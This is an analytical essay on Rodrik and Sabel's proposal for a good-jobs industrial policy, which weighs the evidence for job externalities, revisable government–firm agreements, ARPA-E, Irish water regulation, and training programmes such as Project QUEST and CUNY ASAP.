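# Rodrik and Sabel's "Building a Good Jobs Economy"

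## The shortage of good jobs as a market failure

In *Building a Good Jobs Economy* (2019), the economist Dani Rodrik of Harvard's Kennedy School and the legal scholar Charles Sabel of Columbia Law School examine why both rich and poor countries have too few stable, decently paid jobs, and what governments could do about it. Their central economic claim is that the shortage is a market failure, in which employers create fewer good jobs than would be best for society because much of the benefit goes to people other than the employer.

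Rodrik and Sabel first presented the idea to general readers in an op-ed, *An Industrial Policy for Good Jobs*, on 8 May 2019. The World Economic Forum republished it that month under a different title, and Social Europe ran it again in June. They mention "a recent paper" in the op-ed, so a draft existed by then. They revised the paper in November 2019, Harvard issued that revision as a working paper in January 2020, and in 2022 it became a chapter in the University of Chicago Press collection *A Political Economy of Justice*.

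### Good jobs and the divided economy

Rodrik and Sabel admit that their definition of a good job is "necessarily slippery". They primarily mean stable, formal employment with core labour protections: safe conditions, collective bargaining rights and rules against arbitrary dismissal. The pay should support at least a middle-class life by regional standards and allow some saving. More broadly, they want jobs to offer career paths, responsibility, flexibility and some fulfilment. (For service work, Rodrik later put more weight on skills, voice and discretion, as Brookings explains in *An industrial policy for good jobs*.) They set no wage threshold, leaving each community to choose its own standard and revise it as productivity and living costs change. That is sensible for a policy meant to suit very different economies, but nobody can count the missing jobs until a standard is chosen, so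 it is hard to say how large the market failure is.

Rodrik and Sabel attribute the shortage of good jobs to productive dualism. A small, advanced part of the economy, mostly in big cities, thrives on new technology and pays well, while a much larger part neither contributes to innovation nor gains from it. Technical change has always destroyed jobs, but when machines displaced farm workers in the 19th and early 20th centuries, those workers could move into factories, where productivity and wages were higher. Deindustrialization later pushed factory workers into services, where pay and conditions were often worse. Rodrik and Sabel think automation and digital technology make the problem worse because the gains stay in a few industries and cities.

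Rodrik and Sabel find the usual remedies too indirect. Taxes and transfers take the structure of production as given and compensate the losers. Education, a universal basic income and social wealth funds give people more skills or money without ensuring that firms put them to productive use. Keynesian demand management (public spending or tax cuts that bring an economy up to its existing capacity) does little to change what that capacity consists of. Tougher antitrust enforcement might weaken the power of large employers to hold down wages, but only partly and slowly. Rodrik and Sabel want redistribution, demand management and antitrust to complement more direct measures: helping existing firms become more productive, helping start-ups and local firms grow, and training workers for the jobs that result. Their objection to education is the weakest of these, because training is a third of their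 own plan and their real objection is to training that doesn't lead to a job.

### From a hiring decision to a social cost

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides, as when a factory pollutes a river and leaves the clean-up to the towns downstream. To show that jobs involve externalities too, Rodrik and Sabel start with the firm, which treats labour as an input and the market wage as its price. In the short run, the wage determines how many people the firm hires. Over a few years, it also determines what equipment the firm buys. When wages rise, whether because workers produce more or because they bargain harder, the firm looks for technology that needs fewer workers. Society then faces a trade-off between the quality of jobs and their number, since a higher wage floor generally comes with more unemployment or fewer hours.

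The market fails because the price a firm responds to leaves out harm to other people. Rodrik and Sabel argue that where middle-class jobs disappear, more families break up, drug abuse and crime increase, and voters turn to authoritarian politicians. These harms fall on spouses, children, neighbours and taxpayers rather than on the firm, so the firm ignores them when it chooses between a machine and a worker, or between a well-designed job and a poor one. Rodrik (2023) restated the argument and added a second inefficiency, which is that productive technologies stay confined to a few firms. This is a separate problem, because slow diffusion of technology would waste output even in a country where bad jobs did no harm to families or politics.

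A footnote in "Building a Good Jobs Economy" cites Austin, Glaeser and Summers (2018), who estimated in *Jobs for the Heartland* that a man out of work imposes costs on other people equal to 0.21 to 0.36 times the wage of a low-income worker. Suppose a job pays $30,000 but the person hired would bring the firm only $28,000. The firm does not hire, because it would lose $2,000. If that person would otherwise have no work, hiring them would save other people between $6,300 and $10,800. The wage only moves money from the firm to the worker, so society would gain at least $4,300 to $8,800 from a job that no profit-seeking firm will create. A Pigovian subsidy, a payment to the firm equal to the external benefit, would more than cover the firm's loss, but Rodrik and Sabel doubt that a government could know enough to set one.

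This calculation depends on the accuracy of the ratios. Austin and colleagues compared American men aged 25 to 54 who were out of work with low-income men in work, whose wages averaged about $19,000. The men without work received some $4,900 more a year in public support and paid about $800 less in tax. Assuming that half of the disability payments would have continued even if the men had worked, Austin and colleagues put the public cost at $4,000, or 21% of the wage. Roughly a quarter of the jobless men lived with their parents, and the cost of supporting them, averaged over all the jobless men, added $2,900, for a total of $6,900, or 36%. Austin and colleagues call their numbers "quite debatable". It is also not obvious that these costs rise with the wage offered. If they are fixed in dollars, the benefit of the $30,000 job would be $4,000 to $6,900, which is smaller than the ratios imply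 but still enough to justify the hire.

A more serious difficulty is that these figures compare no job with a low-paid job, so they measure the value to others of any job at all. Austin and colleagues chose to study joblessness because it appears to be a far worse outcome than low-paid work. Their ratios show no external benefit from replacing a $19,000 job with a $30,000 one. Employed men living alone in their data paid about $9,400 a year in tax on average, and those with low incomes paid about $1,300, which hints that an average job is worth some $8,000 a year more to other taxpayers than a poor one. But the men in average jobs surely differ in skill and experience from the men in poor ones, so giving a man a better job would not produce the whole difference.

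Rodrik and Sabel's case does not depend on the footnote, which leaves out the social and political costs that they believe are "much higher". They give no figure for those costs, so support for the claim has to come from the studies they cite.

### What the trade shocks show

Most of those studies use the same natural experiment, the surge of Chinese manufactured exports after about 1990. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019) took the title and hypothesis of *When Work Disappears* from the sociologist William Julius Wilson, who had traced broken families, drugs and crime in American inner cities to the loss of blue-collar work. They divided the US mainland into 722 commuting zones, each roughly a local labour market, and measured how exposed each zone's industries were to Chinese imports between 1990 and 2014. Imports can also rise because American buyers want more goods, so they predicted each zone's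 exposure from Chinese sales to eight other rich countries, which isolates the growth that originated in China.

In an average zone, Chinese imports rose by about one percentage point of the US market per decade. A rise of that size cut the share of adults aged 18 to 39 working in manufacturing by 1.1 points. Among people aged 18 to 25, the share of men neither working nor studying rose by 0.66 points relative to women. The gap between male and female deaths among young adults averaged 936 per 100,000 over a decade. The rise in imports widened it by 64, mostly through deaths from drugs and alcohol, HIV/AIDS and homicide. Suicides and accidents showed no clear change. The share of young women who were married fell by about one point, and the share of children in poverty rose by 0.6 points.

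These large effects, from a careful design, are strong evidence that losing factory work harms people who never worked in the factory. But they support the argument about good jobs less well than the paper suggests. When Autor and colleagues separated industries that mainly employed men from those that mainly employed women, the family effects ran in opposite directions. A one-point shock to men's industries raised the share of mothers who were unmarried by 3.3 points, while the same shock to women's industries lowered it by 2.6. Rodrik and Sabel's definition of a good job doesn't depend on whether a man or a woman holds it. Men's earnings relative to women's seem to have driven the change in marriage, and a policy that simply created more good jobs would affect relative earnings only by accident. The shocks also both destroyed jobs and reduced earnings, so the results cannot separate the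 harm of having a bad job from the harm of having no job.

The paper's most striking political evidence concerns the 2016 US presidential election. In *A Note on the Effect of Rising Trade Exposure on the 2016 Presidential Election*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2016) compared changes in the Republican vote across counties between 2000 and 2016. Each additional percentage point of Chinese import penetration raised the Republican share of the two-party vote by an estimated 1.67 points. They also estimated how closely fought states would have voted if imports had grown less. With half the import growth, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have gone to Hillary Clinton, who would have won the electoral college by 278 to 260. If import growth had been only a quarter smaller, Pennsylvania would have stayed Republican and Donald Trump would still have won.

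The reversal is fragile because the estimate of 1.67 has a standard error of 0.70. If the true value were 1.1, Trump would still have won Pennsylvania and with it the presidency. Autor and colleagues also warn that the exercise is not a realistic alternative history, since the same imports had already changed the make-up of Congress and may have influenced who won the Republican nomination. However, they see little reason to think that the exercise overstates the effect.

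Later work has supported the direction of the finding but complicated its meaning. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi reported "strong though not definitive evidence" of an ideological shift in trade-exposed areas in *Importing Political Polarization* (2020), the full study to which the election note was an appendix. Exposed counties moved toward Republican presidential candidates. In congressional elections, the effect on the Republican vote share was small and in some years negative, but the party won more seats because its gains came in competitive districts. Exposed counties with white majorities became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while exposed majority-minority counties became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Baccini and Weymouth studied layoffs directly and found that they turned white voters against the incumbent party but had no such effect on non-white voters.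 Job loss therefore does not produce a populist vote by itself, and much depends on who loses work and how politicians respond.

Automation is a rival explanation. *Political Machinery* (2018) tested exposure to industrial robots against trade and offshoring, and in its counterfactual the same three states went to Clinton. They also did in a simulation by Baccini and Weymouth based on layoffs. These results do not contradict one another. On the count that Autor and colleagues used, Trump's margin was 1.24% in Pennsylvania, 0.81% in Wisconsin and 0.27% in Michigan, so almost any influence of moderate size could have decided the outcome. For the same reason, knowing that an influence swung the election tells us little about its size. Robots would fit Rodrik and Sabel's argument at least as well as imports do, since their externality concerns choices by firms, such as buying a robot.

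The closest evidence on job quality comes from Sweden. As Rodrik and Sabel recount it, Dal Bò and co-authors (2018) studied reforms after 2006 in which a Conservative-led government cut taxes and social insurance, widening the income gap between people with steady jobs and those who were unemployed or in temporary work. The financial crisis widened it further. The anti-immigrant Sweden Democrats gained most where the gap was largest and where more people in steady jobs were vulnerable to losing them. Local exposure to immigrants had no systematic relation to support for the right. Rodrik and Sabel conclude that the decline of secure, good jobs matters more than cultural hostility. But the reforms had already widened the gap through taxes and benefits before the crisis affected jobs. If cuts in transfers helped the far right, more generous transfers, which the paper ranks as a secondary remedy,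 might have held it back.

Rodrik and Sabel also cite work by Colantone and Stanig that links Chinese imports to the Leave vote in Britain's 2016 referendum and to support for nationalist parties in fifteen European countries. The pattern is therefore not limited to America. Counting these votes as an external cost requires further argument, because the people who voted for Leave or for Trump presumably did not regard the result as damage. The argument is stronger when it relies on studies that found weaker support for democracy itself, or more authoritarian values, in places that trade had hit hard. But nobody has estimated even that harm in money, and without an estimate it is impossible to say how much a government should spend to prevent it.

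### Related models

Two recent models formalize related externalities. In *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), firms invest too little in work designed around people, because trained workers take their skills to other employers, competitors copy good designs, and the savings from healthier staff go to public health budgets. The right subsidy for each workplace feature equals its marginal external benefit. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that automates also removes its former workers' spending, but when there are N firms it bears only a fraction of the loss. The resulting excess automation is proportional to 1 − 1/N, so it is zero for a single firm and grows with the number of competitors. In the model, even the firms earn lower profits than if they had all automated less.

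Both models support the general argument that a firm which ignores a cost to others will use too little labour, or use it badly. Neither includes broken families or authoritarian votes, so neither can be used to calculate the figure that Rodrik and Sabel lack. Some evidence also weighs against a large spending effect at the bottom of the labour market. Austin and colleagues found that long-term jobless men living alone spent about $20,700 a year, against $28,100 for comparable low-income men in work, and concluded that moving people into low-wage jobs would do little for demand. The effect could be much larger for well-paid workers, who have more income to lose.

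### Can good jobs pay for themselves?

Zeynep Ton, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, would explain the shortage differently. As a doctoral student she noticed that at chains such as the bookseller Borders, products often got lost after reaching the shop, as MIT Technology Review recounts in *Working wonders* (2020). In her book *The Good Jobs Strategy*, she argues that retailers who spend too little on staff suffer errors, poor service and lost sales, that the lost sales then seem to justify further cuts, and that better pay and training reverse the cycle. An interview with her in Founding Fuel (2015) cites Costco and Trader Joe's as firms that have made this work. If she is right about most employers, the shortage of good jobs is largely a failure of management, and the remedy is to show managers that providing better jobs is in their own interest.

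Rodrik had conceded part of this before the paper appeared, in his 2019 column *The good jobs challenge*. He accepted that large firms often gain from treating employees better, through lower turnover and higher productivity, but held that the deeper problem was structural and that firms acting alone could not solve it. In the paper, he and Sabel answer Ton by citing *In Search of the High Road*, a review by her MIT colleague Paul Osterman of research on turnover, employee effort, workplace organization and minimum wages. According to MIT Sloan's summary, Osterman's harsher reading is that better pay improves a company's performance, but by less than it costs. His milder reading is that little or no evidence shows such practices to be neutral or good for profits, and that the question remains open. He also points out that some of the celebrated firms are privately held or have founders with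 unusually strong values, and that success stories leave out firms that tried the same thing and failed.

Osterman's review weakens Ton's conclusion more than her mechanism. Suppose a firm spends $10,000 more on a worker and recovers $8,000 through lower turnover and better service. Ton's effects are then real and large, but the firm is still $2,000 worse off, so the case for public support rests on the externality argument. If a firm recovers the whole $10,000, no market failure prevents it from making the investment, and good advice would cost less than a subsidy. Nobody knows how many firms are in each position. Rodrik and Sabel judge that the vast majority may not be inclined to create more good jobs unless public agencies offer them something in return, such as services tailored to the firm or tax relief.

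## Revisable agreements between government and firms

If employers create too few good jobs because they ignore the benefit to other people, the textbook remedy is to pay them for that benefit. Rodrik and Sabel reject a general employment subsidy because the government doesn't know how large the benefit is, needs several instruments at once, and cannot say in advance exactly what it wants. They propose that public agencies and firms agree on provisional goals, review progress together regularly, and revise both the goals and the methods as they learn. This proposal is the most original part of the paper and the hardest to test.

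### The case against a simple subsidy

A subsidy sets what the government pays for each job and lets firms decide how many to create, while a quantity target sets the number of jobs but leaves their cost uncertain. *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, compares the two when a government must choose before it knows firms' costs. Rodrik and Sabel cite it to show that a target can be better.

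Suppose that marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, rises with output at slope C'', while marginal benefit falls at slope B'', which is therefore negative. After the government has chosen, a shock with variance σ² moves the marginal cost curve up or down. Under a target, firms produce the required amount whatever it costs. Under a subsidy, they produce less when costs turn out high and more when costs turn out low, which saves σ²/(2C'') on average. But society loses more from a shortfall than it gains from an equal excess, so fluctuating output has a cost of its own, which averages −B''σ²/(2C''²). Subtracting this loss from the saving gives the advantage of the subsidy over the target:

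Δ = σ²(B'' + C'') / (2C''²)

If σ² and C'' both equal 1, a B'' of −3 makes Δ −1, and the target does better. A B'' of −0.5 makes Δ +0.25, and the subsidy does better. A steep marginal benefit curve means that narrowly missing the right quantity does great harm, as when a rescue operation needs a certain number of flights. Rodrik and Sabel think good jobs may be similar, because the harm to a community with too few of them could far exceed the burden of an excessive target on firms. They don't estimate either slope. A town might collapse once it loses enough jobs to close its school or hospital, but the harm might also grow steadily with each lost job, in which case a subsidy would do better.

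Uncertainty about the size of the externality, and so about benefits, does not favour a target either. It is absent from the formula because it harms both instruments equally as long as it is independent of costs, as Weitzman (2018) reiterates in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*. Pizer and Prest note an exception when benefits and costs move together. This could matter for jobs, since a recession may make good jobs expensive to create just when communities need them most, and a subsidy would then let hiring fall. In the example where the subsidy's advantage is 0.25, a covariance above 0.25 between the cost and benefit shocks would make the target better.

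Having many firms favors a uniform subsidy over separate targets, because the subsidy draws more jobs from the firms that can create them cheaply. Weitzman showed that when n firms have independent costs, their fluctuations in output partly cancel, so the resulting loss shrinks to 1/n of its size with one firm. With B'' at −3, the target has an advantage of 1 when there is one firm, but the subsidy has an advantage of 0.35 when there are ten. A jobs policy aimed at many small and varied employers is closer to the case of many firms, unless a shock such as a recession moves all their costs together.

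Weitzman compared a fixed price with a fixed quantity, so even a clear result in favor of quantities would support a fixed target, not a negotiated one. A government could also combine the two instruments. According to the 2018 paper, a fixed price with a floor and a ceiling on quantity does better than either instrument alone. The 1974 comparison stops mattering if planners can adjust their instruments continually and firms respond at once. Frequent reviews would bring policy somewhat closer to that situation, so the formula cannot be used to justify them.

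The case for negotiation therefore has to rest on two reasons, the need for many instruments and the difficulty of specifying the goal. The first is persuasive. One firm may lack trained staff, another may need management advice or a better road, and a payment per job supplies none of these directly. An agency has to learn from each firm what is holding it back. The second reason is weaker than Rodrik and Sabel suggest. They are right that what counts as a good job, and how many a region can create, vary by place and change over time. But a legislature can set a wage threshold and revise it every few years, as many do with the minimum wage, and one of Rodrik and Sabel's own options includes such a threshold.

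### Contracts without fixed terms

Rodrik and Sabel point to contracts in biotechnology, information technology and advanced manufacturing in which the parties cannot specify in advance what each will deliver, because nobody yet knows what is feasible. They agree instead on a broad goal, interim milestones, joint reviews and a procedure for deciding whether to continue. The reviews also let each side judge how capable and honest the other is. As the partners come to depend on each other's skills, cheating becomes less attractive.

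A regulator deals with firms that did not volunteer, so it also needs a threat. Rodrik and Sabel borrow the term "penalty default" from contract law for a severe sanction that pushes firms to disclose information and cooperate. The regulator applies it to firms that refuse to report, report dishonestly, or persistently fail to achieve what others in a similar position have achieved. The sanction can go as far as excluding a firm from the market. A firm that keeps its old methods therefore risks being penalized, because a competitor may at any time show that better results are possible.

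### ARPA-E

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy, or ARPA-E, funds American energy research that is too uncertain for private investors. Congress created it in 2007 on the model of DARPA, the defence research agency. A programme director looks for a missing capability, such as a battery cheap enough to make a cleaner electricity grid affordable, and tests the research plan at workshops with outside experts. Applicants submit a short concept paper and then a full proposal, and may rebut the reviewers' criticisms. The winners negotiate milestones with the agency and report every quarter. When a team misses a milestone, staff visit and call more often, and may reset the goal so the team can try another approach. If nothing works, the director sends a letter warning that the project may end.

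According to Rodrik and Sabel, ARPA-E adds or deletes milestones in 45% of its projects, not counting changes to the content of existing ones. The agency also seems to seek out uncertainty. Reviewers' scores barely predict which projects it funds, and among projects with the same score it favours those on which reviewers disagree most. Its projects are more likely than others in the Department of Energy to yield both a publication and a patent. This is good evidence that ARPA-E takes risks and revises its projects, but not that the revisions improve results. Showing that would require comparing its projects with similar ones whose milestones stayed fixed.

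Rodrik and Sabel thought in 2019 that ARPA-E was too young for anyone to judge its long-term effects. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, have reviewed it twice. *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) identified active project management and the authority of programme directors as important features, but cautioned that "their presence does not ensure success". The second review, published in August 2026, was much more favourable. According to Hiar's *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (2026), the review found that ARPA-E has provided more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects since 2009, and that at least 173 companies have emerged from those projects and raised a further $15.2 billion from private equity investors.

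That is roughly $3.60 of private money for each public dollar, an impressive ratio for such risky research. The ratio overstates the agency's effect because some of the companies would have found investors anyway, and it does not distinguish the effect of revisable milestones from that of the money or good staff. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the reviewers nevertheless urged Congress to keep funding the agency reliably.

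Congress has not done so. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists ARPA-E's budget as $460 million in 2025 and $350 million in 2026, and the department requests only $200.3 million for 2027. The agency is still experimenting with its procedures. *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies* (Patel 2026) describes the most recent experiment, a quicker way of funding exploratory research. But unstable funding is a serious problem for a method that depends on long relationships, because a firm will hesitate to reorganize its work around an agreement with an agency that may lose nearly half its budget the following year.

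### Irish dairy farms

Rodrik and Sabel think the shortage of good jobs is more like pollution from farms than like a gap in basic science. A gap in science only has to be filled once, but a remedy for pollution that works in one field may fail in the next. They use Irish dairy farming as their example.

Irish cows feed mainly on grass, which keeps costs low and helps Ireland sell 90% of its dairy output abroad. A 2010 strategy aimed to raise milk production 50% by 2020, and by 2017 production had grown 47%, to 7.27 billion litres. Larger herds produce more manure, and rain can wash its nitrogen and phosphorus into rivers.

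Two EU laws require Ireland to control this pollution. The Nitrates Directive of 1991 sets exact concentration limits. Farms that don't comply risk fines or the loss of their EU payments. A country that misses its limits faces severe sanctions unless it submits an improvement plan to obtain a derogation (a temporary exemption). The Water Framework Directive of 2000 has the vaguer goal of "good water", meaning water close to its natural state for a river or lake of that type. Governments write a plan for each river basin every six years. Until 2027, they can excuse a failure by arguing that the previous plan was technically infeasible or disproportionately expensive. After that, neither excuse will count, and the penalty default takes effect.

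Ireland responded slowly, and mainly because it was failing to comply. In 2008 Teagasc, the state's agricultural advisory service, began studying six catchments, areas that each drain into one body of water, with different soils, geology and types of farming. It found that general rules about nutrients would regularly fail. A poorly drained field with little phosphorus could still pollute because water ran off it quickly, while a well-drained field with alarming levels might not pollute at all. Rodrik and Sabel conclude that a farm's nutrient plan should be a starting point that the farmer and an adviser correct field by field. Local teams also trace the sources of pollution in waters that national and regional reviews have made a priority. The teams' findings can change the targets and the order of work, but the teams cannot ignore the national list.

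The catchment study is strong evidence that uniform rules work badly where conditions vary, but the evidence that iterative governance cleans rivers is much weaker. Rodrik and Sabel call the Irish case a success, but they describe new institutions and give no measurements of Irish water before and after. By their own account, good farming practices in the wider EU often failed to reduce nitrates, and the river basin plans had not met their objectives. In 2019 they expected many countries to miss the 2027 deadline and the EU to revise the directive, partly to reset the penalty default. A government that expects a deadline to move has little reason to fear it. Irish farmers were also under pressure from the numerical limits in the Nitrates Directive, so the case cannot show what open-ended goals would have achieved alone. A fairer test would be whether the rivers improve by 2027 and whether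 the EU punishes countries whose rivers do not.

### Four steps toward an obligation

Rodrik and Sabel expect a jobs policy to face both kinds of uncertainty. A firm may need to master a technology that is new to its region, as in ARPA-E's projects, while the local college fails to teach the necessary skills. The college problem depends on local conditions, as drainage does in Ireland. Rodrik and Sabel propose introducing the policy in four steps.

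The government would start with a law declaring the shortage of good jobs a threat to democracy. The law would also fund voluntary programmes, create an inter-agency body to review progress, and require regulators to develop standards that they can revise. Next, agencies that already oversee vocational training, business advice and similar services would adopt iterative methods, possibly with employment targets. Where no agency has authority, the government would then offer voluntary programmes that help firms with technology, management and training, and perhaps subsidies. Finally, if the voluntary programmes succeeded, it would gradually extend obligations to the firms that had stayed out. Those firms would have to submit credible plans for more and better jobs, and any that persistently failed to comply despite the available help would face penalty defaults.

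Rodrik and Sabel would start with volunteers, though they see no objection in principle to obliging every firm at once. The duties would be vague at first, and imposing them on every firm would take either an extraordinary consensus or a dangerously coercive state. Volunteers would risk only exclusion from the programme, and their experience would produce methods for later use. But the firms that volunteer are those that expect to gain, so success with them is weak evidence that the final, compulsory step would work on the employers it is meant for, who profit from bad jobs. Rodrik later became more cautious about that step. The 2019 paper states that penalty defaults "would be imposed" on laggards, but in the summary in his 2022 proposal they only "might be".

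The paper also describes an intermediate option that lets each firm choose between a tailored compact with public agencies and a fixed schedule. The schedule might offer tax relief to firms that increase the number of employees earning at least y% of the local median wage by x% a year, and penalize those that do not. Rodrik and Sabel expect the choices to reveal which regime is more effective. This is doubtful, because different kinds of firm would choose differently. Suppose the schedule rewards growth of 3%. A firm that already planned to grow by 5% would choose the schedule, collect the relief and change nothing, while a struggling firm would prefer the compact and its services. The schedule would then seem to create more jobs even if the compact did more for every firm that chose it. Assigning some firms at random would solve the problem, but those firms would lose the choice.

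### Capture and the ability to stop

An agency that negotiates with firms individually depends on them for information, and its officials come to know the managers well. This makes favouritism easier than it would be under a subsidy with published terms. Rodrik responds to this worry, and to the familiar complaint that governments cannot pick winners, in the "Questions and Concerns" section of his 2022 proposal. He thinks the complaint misses the point, because anyone who invests under uncertainty will back some failures, and a portfolio without any would be too timid. He would instead ask whether the successes pay for the failures, and whether officials can withdraw support from a project that isn't working.

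Rodrik's main example shows how hard it can be to withdraw support. The solar company Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving $535 million in federal loan guarantees. Its technology made commercial sense only while silicon was expensive, and silicon prices had begun to fall steeply before the government approved the guarantee. But the Obama administration had presented the company as a showcase, and its main private investor was an important fundraiser for the president. Rodrik replies that the same programme guaranteed $465 million for Tesla, which repaid early and became a leading maker of electric cars. This is a fair defence of the programme as a whole, but it does little to address capture, since officials had reason to reconsider Solyndra and political commitment to the company made it hard to cut support. The argument that successes offset failures also applies less well to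 jobs, because a success in one town does not compensate workers in another town where a project failed.

Rodrik also argues that East Asian governments kept in close contact with firms but stayed independent enough to discipline them, which the sociologist Peter Evans called "embedded autonomy". For American evidence, he cites a review by David Neumark and Helen Simpson, who found that subsidies with scrutiny and monitoring tend to do better than enterprise zones, which give tax breaks to any firm in an area. But Neumark and Simpson suggest that one reason may be that firms are paid only if they meet their job or investment targets. That condition is hard, whereas Rodrik wants soft, provisional ones, so the finding supports his emphasis on monitoring more than his willingness to revise the terms. He concedes that capture "cannot be ruled out", but adds that the same is true of almost any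 policy.

### Capacity and accountability

Iterative governance needs officials who can judge a business plan, recognize an honest failure and coordinate agencies they do not command. Rodrik quotes a local development practitioner: "We are at the center of everything, but control nothing." He argues that governments build capacity through practice, so they can start without it. This is plausible for a small voluntary programme, where early mistakes are tolerable, but less reassuring for poor regions, where good jobs are scarcest and local government may also be weakest.

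ARPA-E gives some idea of the cost. The Department of Energy plans for up to 63 staff at the agency in 2026 and allots $40 million, about 11% of the agency's budget, to staff, contractors, travel and other overheads. The agency supervises specialized research teams that competed to take part. A national jobs programme would deal with far more firms, many of them small, and with problems that range from childcare to machine maintenance. It would probably need to group firms by industry or locality, as Rodrik suggests when he encourages firms to pool requests for common services.

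Revisable goals also make it harder for the public to hold anyone responsible. If an agency promises 1,000 good jobs, delivers 400 and lowers the goal to 400, it may have learned something about the local economy or may have failed. Rodrik and Sabel rely on regular reporting, comparison with similar firms, and an inter-agency body that steps in when problems persist as safeguards. They also argue that evaluators should judge the whole system of governance rather than each measure separately, since the measures are supposed to differ between places. This is reasonable, but evaluators need some standard that the agency cannot revise. A government could let milestones change while it publishes the same indicators of local wages and employment every year, and compare participating regions with similar ones outside the programme.

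Outside auditors would help too, because an agency that closely tracks a project's technical progress may not pay equal attention to what the public was promised in return. ARPA-E reviews its projects quarterly, yet the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Additional Action Would Assist the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2026) recommended a further step to ensure that recipients comply with a fixed requirement to manufacture in the United States. The agency's managers agreed.

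### The place of workers

Rodrik and Sabel include collective bargaining rights in their definition of a good job but give unions no specific role in their four steps. They acknowledge that collective bargaining is the best-known way for interested parties to make decisions jointly. In their view, it has failed for decades because it adapted poorly to uncertain and varied conditions and because insiders protected themselves at the expense of outsiders. They would have all the parties involved continually scrutinize every decision, under public oversight.

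The criticism of insiders has some force, but it applies to established firms too, and they are central to the design. Leaving unions at the margin also makes penalty defaults harder to apply. These defaults depend on detecting false reports, and employees are often the first to know that a promised career path does not exist or that managers have ignored a safety rule, but they need protection to speak up. In 2022 Rodrik moved some way toward this view, calling the participation of worker and community organizations essential to prevent capture and supporting separate policies to strengthen labour's bargaining power. He did not say whether worker organizations could veto an agreement or demand a penalty, so their influence would depend on each locality's rules.

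Rodrik and Sabel also address the broader objection that governments, firms and workers do not trust one another enough for this approach to work. They reply that trust can develop through joint work rather than having to exist beforehand. The parties can start with a thin consensus, learn from each review whether the others are competent and sincere, and make larger commitments as confidence grows. A wide coalition for good jobs could form in the same way. This argument fits the research contracts on which they model their proposal, where both sides want the project and either can leave. It is less convincing for their final step, when the state would compel firms that had declined to join. Trust among the volunteers would not win over those firms, and the government would need a political majority willing to overrule them.

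## Evidence from job programmes and the response in policy

Energy research and dairy farming are only analogies for a jobs policy, so Rodrik and Sabel take their direct evidence from American training programmes. They think agencies have applied the principles of iterative governance most consistently in these programmes, which they contrast with two large subsidy deals that collapsed. Later results show that the best training programmes can raise earnings for a decade or more, but provide much less evidence on whether a public agency can persuade employers to offer better jobs.

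### Project QUEST

Two faith-based community organizations founded Project QUEST in San Antonio in 1992, after a wave of plant closings. The city's new jobs in health care and computing required skills the displaced workers lacked. QUEST asks employers what skills they need, helps community colleges plan suitable courses, and supports low-income adults who study full-time. Each student works with a counsellor to put together a package of help, which may cover tuition, childcare, rent, transport or a problem such as domestic violence. They meet weekly, one-on-one or in a small group, so the counsellor can adjust the package before a setback makes the student drop out. The early managers, many of them from military recruiting, built a computer system to track each student's progress.

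Between 2006 and 2008, researchers randomly assigned 410 people who wanted health-care training either to QUEST or to a control group. Rodrik and Sabel understate the result when they report that participants were earning roughly 10% more nine years after leaving the programme. According to Straight Talk on Evidence's *Not all program effects fade* (2019), participants earned $33,496 in the ninth year after they entered the trial, 20% more than the control group's $28,006. Their total gain over the nine years was $20,753, or about $2,300 a year. Rodrik and Sabel's lower figure may come from this average, which includes two early years when participants earned less than the control group because they were studying.

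The gains have lasted, although the differences in the last two years studied were not statistically significant. *Project QUEST* (2024) puts the gains at 15–20%, or about $6,000 a year, between the ninth and fourteenth years. The programme cost about $14,400 per person. The news site San Antonio Report puts the average total gain over 14 years at $54,000, and at nearly $139,000 for people who enrolled between the ages of 35 and 64. CLEAR's *Eleven Year Gains*, a US Labor Department review completed in June 2026, gives the eleven-year study its high rating for causal evidence. It also warns that the researchers ran many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran, so some of their significant results are probably due to chance, which is a reason to treat the figure for older participants with caution.

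The trial compared the whole of QUEST with whatever help the control group could find elsewhere. It therefore cannot show whether QUEST's weekly adjustments made it more effective than a fixed package of tuition and childcare, which is what Rodrik and Sabel need to know. To find out, researchers would have to assign some students to each version.

San Antonio has since tried to expand the model. Voters approved a sales tax to fund Ready to Work, a programme that uses QUEST as one of its four contractors. By October 2024, 59% of those who completed training had found a full-time job paying at least $15 an hour within six months, short of the 80% goal, and 77% had found one within a year. The official in charge told San Antonio Report that a job found after nine or ten months was not a failure. He may be right, but counting those later jobs as successes could also loosen a target the programme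 missed. The community organization behind QUEST wanted the city to push local employers harder to commit to hiring.

### ASAP in New York and Ohio

The City University of New York launched its Accelerated Study in Associate Programs (ASAP) in 2007. For up to three years, ASAP gives full-time community college students a dedicated adviser, tutoring, free textbooks, help with transport, and money for tuition that other aid does not cover. In the trial that Rodrik and Sabel cite, nearly 40% of students offered ASAP graduated within three years, compared with 22% of the control group.

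That lead shrank as other students caught up. *Supporting Community College Students from Start to Degree Completion* (Weiss, Ratledge and colleagues, 2019) estimated that it had fallen to 10 percentage points after six years. *The 14-Year Effects of CUNY ASAP on Educational and Labor Market Outcomes* (Weiss, Hill and colleagues, August 2026) reported that 57.7% of the ASAP group and 50% of the control group had degrees after 14 years. It found no statistically discernible effect on annual earnings in New York State.

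Three Ohio colleges that copied ASAP closely have had better results. After three years, 35% of their ASAP students had degrees, against 19% of the control group. In *From Learning to Earning*, Hill, Warner and Sommo (2025) found that the gap had stayed near 15 percentage points for five years, which suggests that many of these students would otherwise never have graduated. In the eighth year, the ASAP group earned $27,934 on average, $3,337 (14%) more than the control group.

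Part of the difference between the two places may come from how many extra students graduated. CCRC (2026), a research centre at Columbia's Teachers College, estimates that people whose highest qualification is a CUNY associate degree earn about $9,700 a year more than those who leave without one. If the degree caused that whole difference, eight more graduates per hundred students would raise average earnings by only about $780, which a trial of 896 students could easily miss. In Ohio, 15 more graduates per hundred would add about $1,450, less than half the measured gain. Extra bachelor's degrees probably explain some of the rest, and chance may too.

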